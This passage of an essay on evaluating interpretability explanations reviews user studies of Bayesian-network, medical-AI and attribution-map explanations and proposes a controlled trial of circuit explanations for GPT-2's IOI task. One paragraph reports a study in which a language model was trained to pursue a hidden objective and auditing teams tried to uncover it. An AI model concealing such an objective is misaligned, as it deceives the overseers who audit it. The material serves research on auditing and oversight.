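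Each participant then saw one prediction about a car accident. In one case, the car had anti-lock brakes but no airbags, and the medical bill was about $10,000. These facts raised the probability of severe damage to the car from 12.8% to 55.3%. Participants rated the prediction alone, then read and rated an explanation with two paths. Most said the explanation was clear, helped them understand and increased their trust.

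The study by Babakov and colleagues can't show that the explanations improved understanding and trust, although they conclude that both improved significantly. The questions before and after the explanation were different, so there is no pair of scores to compare. Nobody rated a second prediction without an explanation, and the paper doesn't report a significance test. The ratings come from only 88 of the 124 people, because the researchers removed anyone who got fewer than four quiz answers right, finished too quickly or gave unusable answers. The results therefore describe the members of the public who had understood the introduction best.

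The written comments are more informative than the ratings. Some participants noticed that the text described a path as "weakly" raising the likelihood of severe damage, while the picture showed a large jump. Both were correct, because the text described one path and the picture showed the effect of all the evidence. A circuit diagram that described one route but displayed the full model's output could easily confuse readers in the same way. Other participants wanted to know why the program had chosen those paths, or where the initial probabilities came from.

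### Questions with right answers

Nyberg, Mascaro and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing verbal, visual and combined explanations for Bayesian Network inferences*, ran a separate study, also with 124 participants. They asked questions with correct answers rather than relying on opinions, and paid participants 25p for each one they got right. After a tutorial, they randomly assigned people to four groups. One group saw only a standard display of the network, and the others also had a verbal explanation, a visual one with colours and animations, or both.

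One of the test networks concerns Dermascare, an invented skin condition that people may catch at Podunk Beach or from a sunscreen. The condition can cause peeling skin, but so can a genetic mutation, which makes explaining away possible. Because the disease is invented, people can't rely on medical knowledge. Nyberg and colleagues also made two versions of each network with different correct answers, so people couldn't consistently guess the answers from the story.

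All three kinds of explanation helped with three kinds of question. The table shows how many times higher the odds of a correct answer were than with the standard display:

| Question about | Verbal | Visual | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The effect of one observation | 10.1 | 5.6 | 13.5 |
| How two causes of one effect interact | 3.9 | 2.7 | 5.2 |
| The paths an effect takes | 4.1 | 4.6 | 9.1 |

These effects are large, since an odds ratio of 13.5 would take someone from 40% correct to 90%. Unlike the INSITE analysis, this one allowed for differences between participants and between questions. Combining words and pictures was significantly better than pictures alone for questions about one observation, and better than words alone for questions about paths.

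But participants could read many of the answers off the screen. One question asked which observation would most increase the probability of Dermascare, and the verbal explanation stated how much each one increased it. A correct answer shows that the interface presented the information clearly, but not that the reader could work out anything new.

A fourth kind of question tested that ability. For example, participants had to predict what would happen if they also learned that someone had eaten an ice cream sold at the beach. The explanations didn't mention ice cream, so participants had to infer that eating one makes a visit to the beach more likely, which in turn makes Dermascare more likely. Nyberg and colleagues found no significant benefit from any kind of explanation on these questions. With only three such questions, a modest benefit could have gone undetected, but the effect was clearly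 smaller than for the ordinary questions about paths.

This result should worry circuit researchers, because being able to read every part of a model is evidently not enough to understand how the parts work together. Wang and colleagues hope that knowing a model's mechanisms will help people predict its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, which is much more like the ice cream question than like reading a label. The Bayesian networks in this study were tiny, with named yes-or-no variables and an accompanying story, yet the median participant got only 62% of the marks on one test network and 52% on the other.

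The comparison somewhat favored the explanations. Nyberg and colleagues wrote them by hand, and users of the standard display could not enter observations or look at the probability tables, as they could in ordinary Bayesian network software. Someone who could enter "ice cream eaten" would have seen the answer. A fair trial of circuit explanations should compare them with what engineers can already do, including running the model on new prompts.

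People also rated the system's usability higher with explanations (57 to 60 out of 100) than without (50). Those who scored better on the questions tended to give higher ratings (a correlation of 0.41), although they did not know their scores. Ratings are therefore some guide to performance, but a correlation of that size still leaves many people who rated the system highly and answered poorly, or the reverse.

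### Following wrong advice

None of these trials tested whether people would reject a Bayesian network's wrong conclusion. A large trial of image-based explanations, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023), did include wrong advice. In it, 457 American clinicians read short cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. On their own, they were right 73.0% of the time. They then saw predictions from a standard AI model and from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. Half of the clinicians also saw explanations that highlighted areas of the chest X-ray.

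| Predictions shown | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change in accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The explanations recovered only 2.3 points of the lost accuracy, which was not statistically significant, though they might have been expected to reveal the bias. A trial with only good advice, like INSITE's, would have produced just the first row and made the explained system look modestly successful.

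A wrong explanation can also do harm when the advice is right. Spitzer and colleagues (2024), in *Don't be Fooled*, gave some of their 160 participants correct AI advice with incorrect explanations. These explanations lowered the joint performance of person and AI. People also picked up faulty reasoning from them, and did worse when they later had to do the task alone. This second effect may be the greater danger for an auditor, because a wrong circuit that predicts the right outputs could leave the auditor with a false idea of the model, which they would then apply to cases the circuit never covered.

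### Trials on the insides of neural networks

No controlled trial seems to have tested whether people can predict, debug or audit a model better with a circuit explanation than without one. Circuit researchers normally test their explanations on the model and then interpret the results themselves. This shows that experts can work with circuits they have spent months studying, but not that circuits help anyone else.

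Researchers have run such tests with simpler explanations of neural networks. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo and colleagues (2020) gave people attribution maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a classifier's answer, and asked them to decide whether the classifier was defective. Participants failed to identify the defective models from the maps and relied mainly on whether the model's answers looked right. The maps show only which pixels matter, so a circuit could contain more useful information. But the result shows why a trial has to separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of seeing the model's outputs.

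*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest thing to a trial with interpretability tools. The researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, then challenged four teams to discover it. Three teams succeeded, using methods that included examining features inside the model, trying to provoke revealing behaviour, and searching the training data. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts, failed.

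Unlike the Bayesian network trials, this exercise used a model with a real fault that the auditors did not know about in advance. But it can't show how much the model's internal features contributed to the teams' success, because the successful teams could also search the training data and there were only four teams. A controlled trial would give some teams the data without the interpretability tools. It would also include models with no hidden objective, to test whether auditors find something suspicious in every model.

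### A trial of circuit explanations

The IOI task would be a good place to start, because researchers already have two circuits for it and nobody knows which would be more useful to a person. Wang and colleagues' original circuit reproduces few of GPT-2 small's errors. The extended version reproduces most of them but is much harder to understand.

The trial could assign people at random to four groups. All four would see the same example prompts with the model's answers, and the first would see nothing else. The second would also get the original circuit with an account of what its heads do, and the third would get the extended circuit. The fourth would get a false version of the extended circuit, equally detailed but with the heads' roles switched. If people did as well with the false circuit as with the true one, any benefit would have to come from something other than the explanation's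 content, such as encouragement to think harder. If they did worse with the false circuit than with examples alone, giving people a wrong explanation would be worse than giving them none.

Participants should be people who might use such explanations, with enough training to know what an attention head is. Researchers should test this knowledge before assigning participants to groups and include everyone they assigned in the results. Every group should have the same amount of time, since people given an explanation may otherwise do better just because they spend longer on the problem.

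In the first task, participants would predict which name the model will choose on new prompts and say how confident they are. They should not be able to run the circuit on these prompts, because the task would then only measure the circuit's error agreement again. Half of the prompts should be ones the model gets wrong. People who assume that GPT-2 always picks the right name would then score 50%, whereas on ordinary prompts they would score over 99%.

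Using so many errors creates a base-rate problem of the kind Elsaesser studied. Suppose people learn a warning sign that appears in 60% of the model's errors and 10% of its correct answers. In the trial, when the sign is present, the chance that the model is wrong is 86%. In ordinary use, where the model gets fewer than 1% of prompts wrong, the chance is about 5%. The researchers should therefore tell participants what share of the prompts are errors, report accuracy separately for errors and correct answers, and calculate what the results would mean at the normal error rate.

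The second task would measure warranted reliance. Participants would read proposals to fix the model by changing particular heads, each with a justification based on the circuit, and approve or reject them. The researchers would already have tested every change on other prompts and would include equal numbers that worked and failed. A group that approved 90% of the changes that worked and 80% of those that failed would be nearly useless as a safeguard, and much worse at telling them apart than a group that approved 70% and 30%. The group with only examples would read the same proposals, to show how well people can judge them without a circuit.

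A third task could let participants look for faults themselves. They would receive several copies of the model, some with a planted fault, and say which copies were faulty and what was wrong with them. In this task they should be free to run the model, as real auditors would be. Scoring should compare their answers with the known faults instead of relying on an expert's impression of how well they did, and it should count false alarms as well as missed faults.

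The number of participants matters more than the number of questions. Suppose each person makes 40 predictions, average accuracy is about 60%, and people's underlying accuracy varies with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The trial would need about 100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point improvement. If the researchers wrongly treated all the predictions as independent, they would calculate that they needed only 38 per group.

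Finding 400 people who can read a circuit may be impossible. With 25 people in each group, the trial could still reliably detect a difference of 10 points between two groups. It would be worth running at that size, because a smaller improvement in predictions may not justify the effort of learning to read the circuit. The researchers should choose the main comparison in advance, preferably between the extended circuit and the examples alone.

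Questions about clarity, usefulness and trust should come last, so that they don't influence how people do the tasks. Researchers can then check whether the people who felt they understood the circuit also predicted the model's behavior correctly. Some task questions should be impossible to answer from the explanation and include "can't tell" as an option, to test whether readers know the limits of their understanding.
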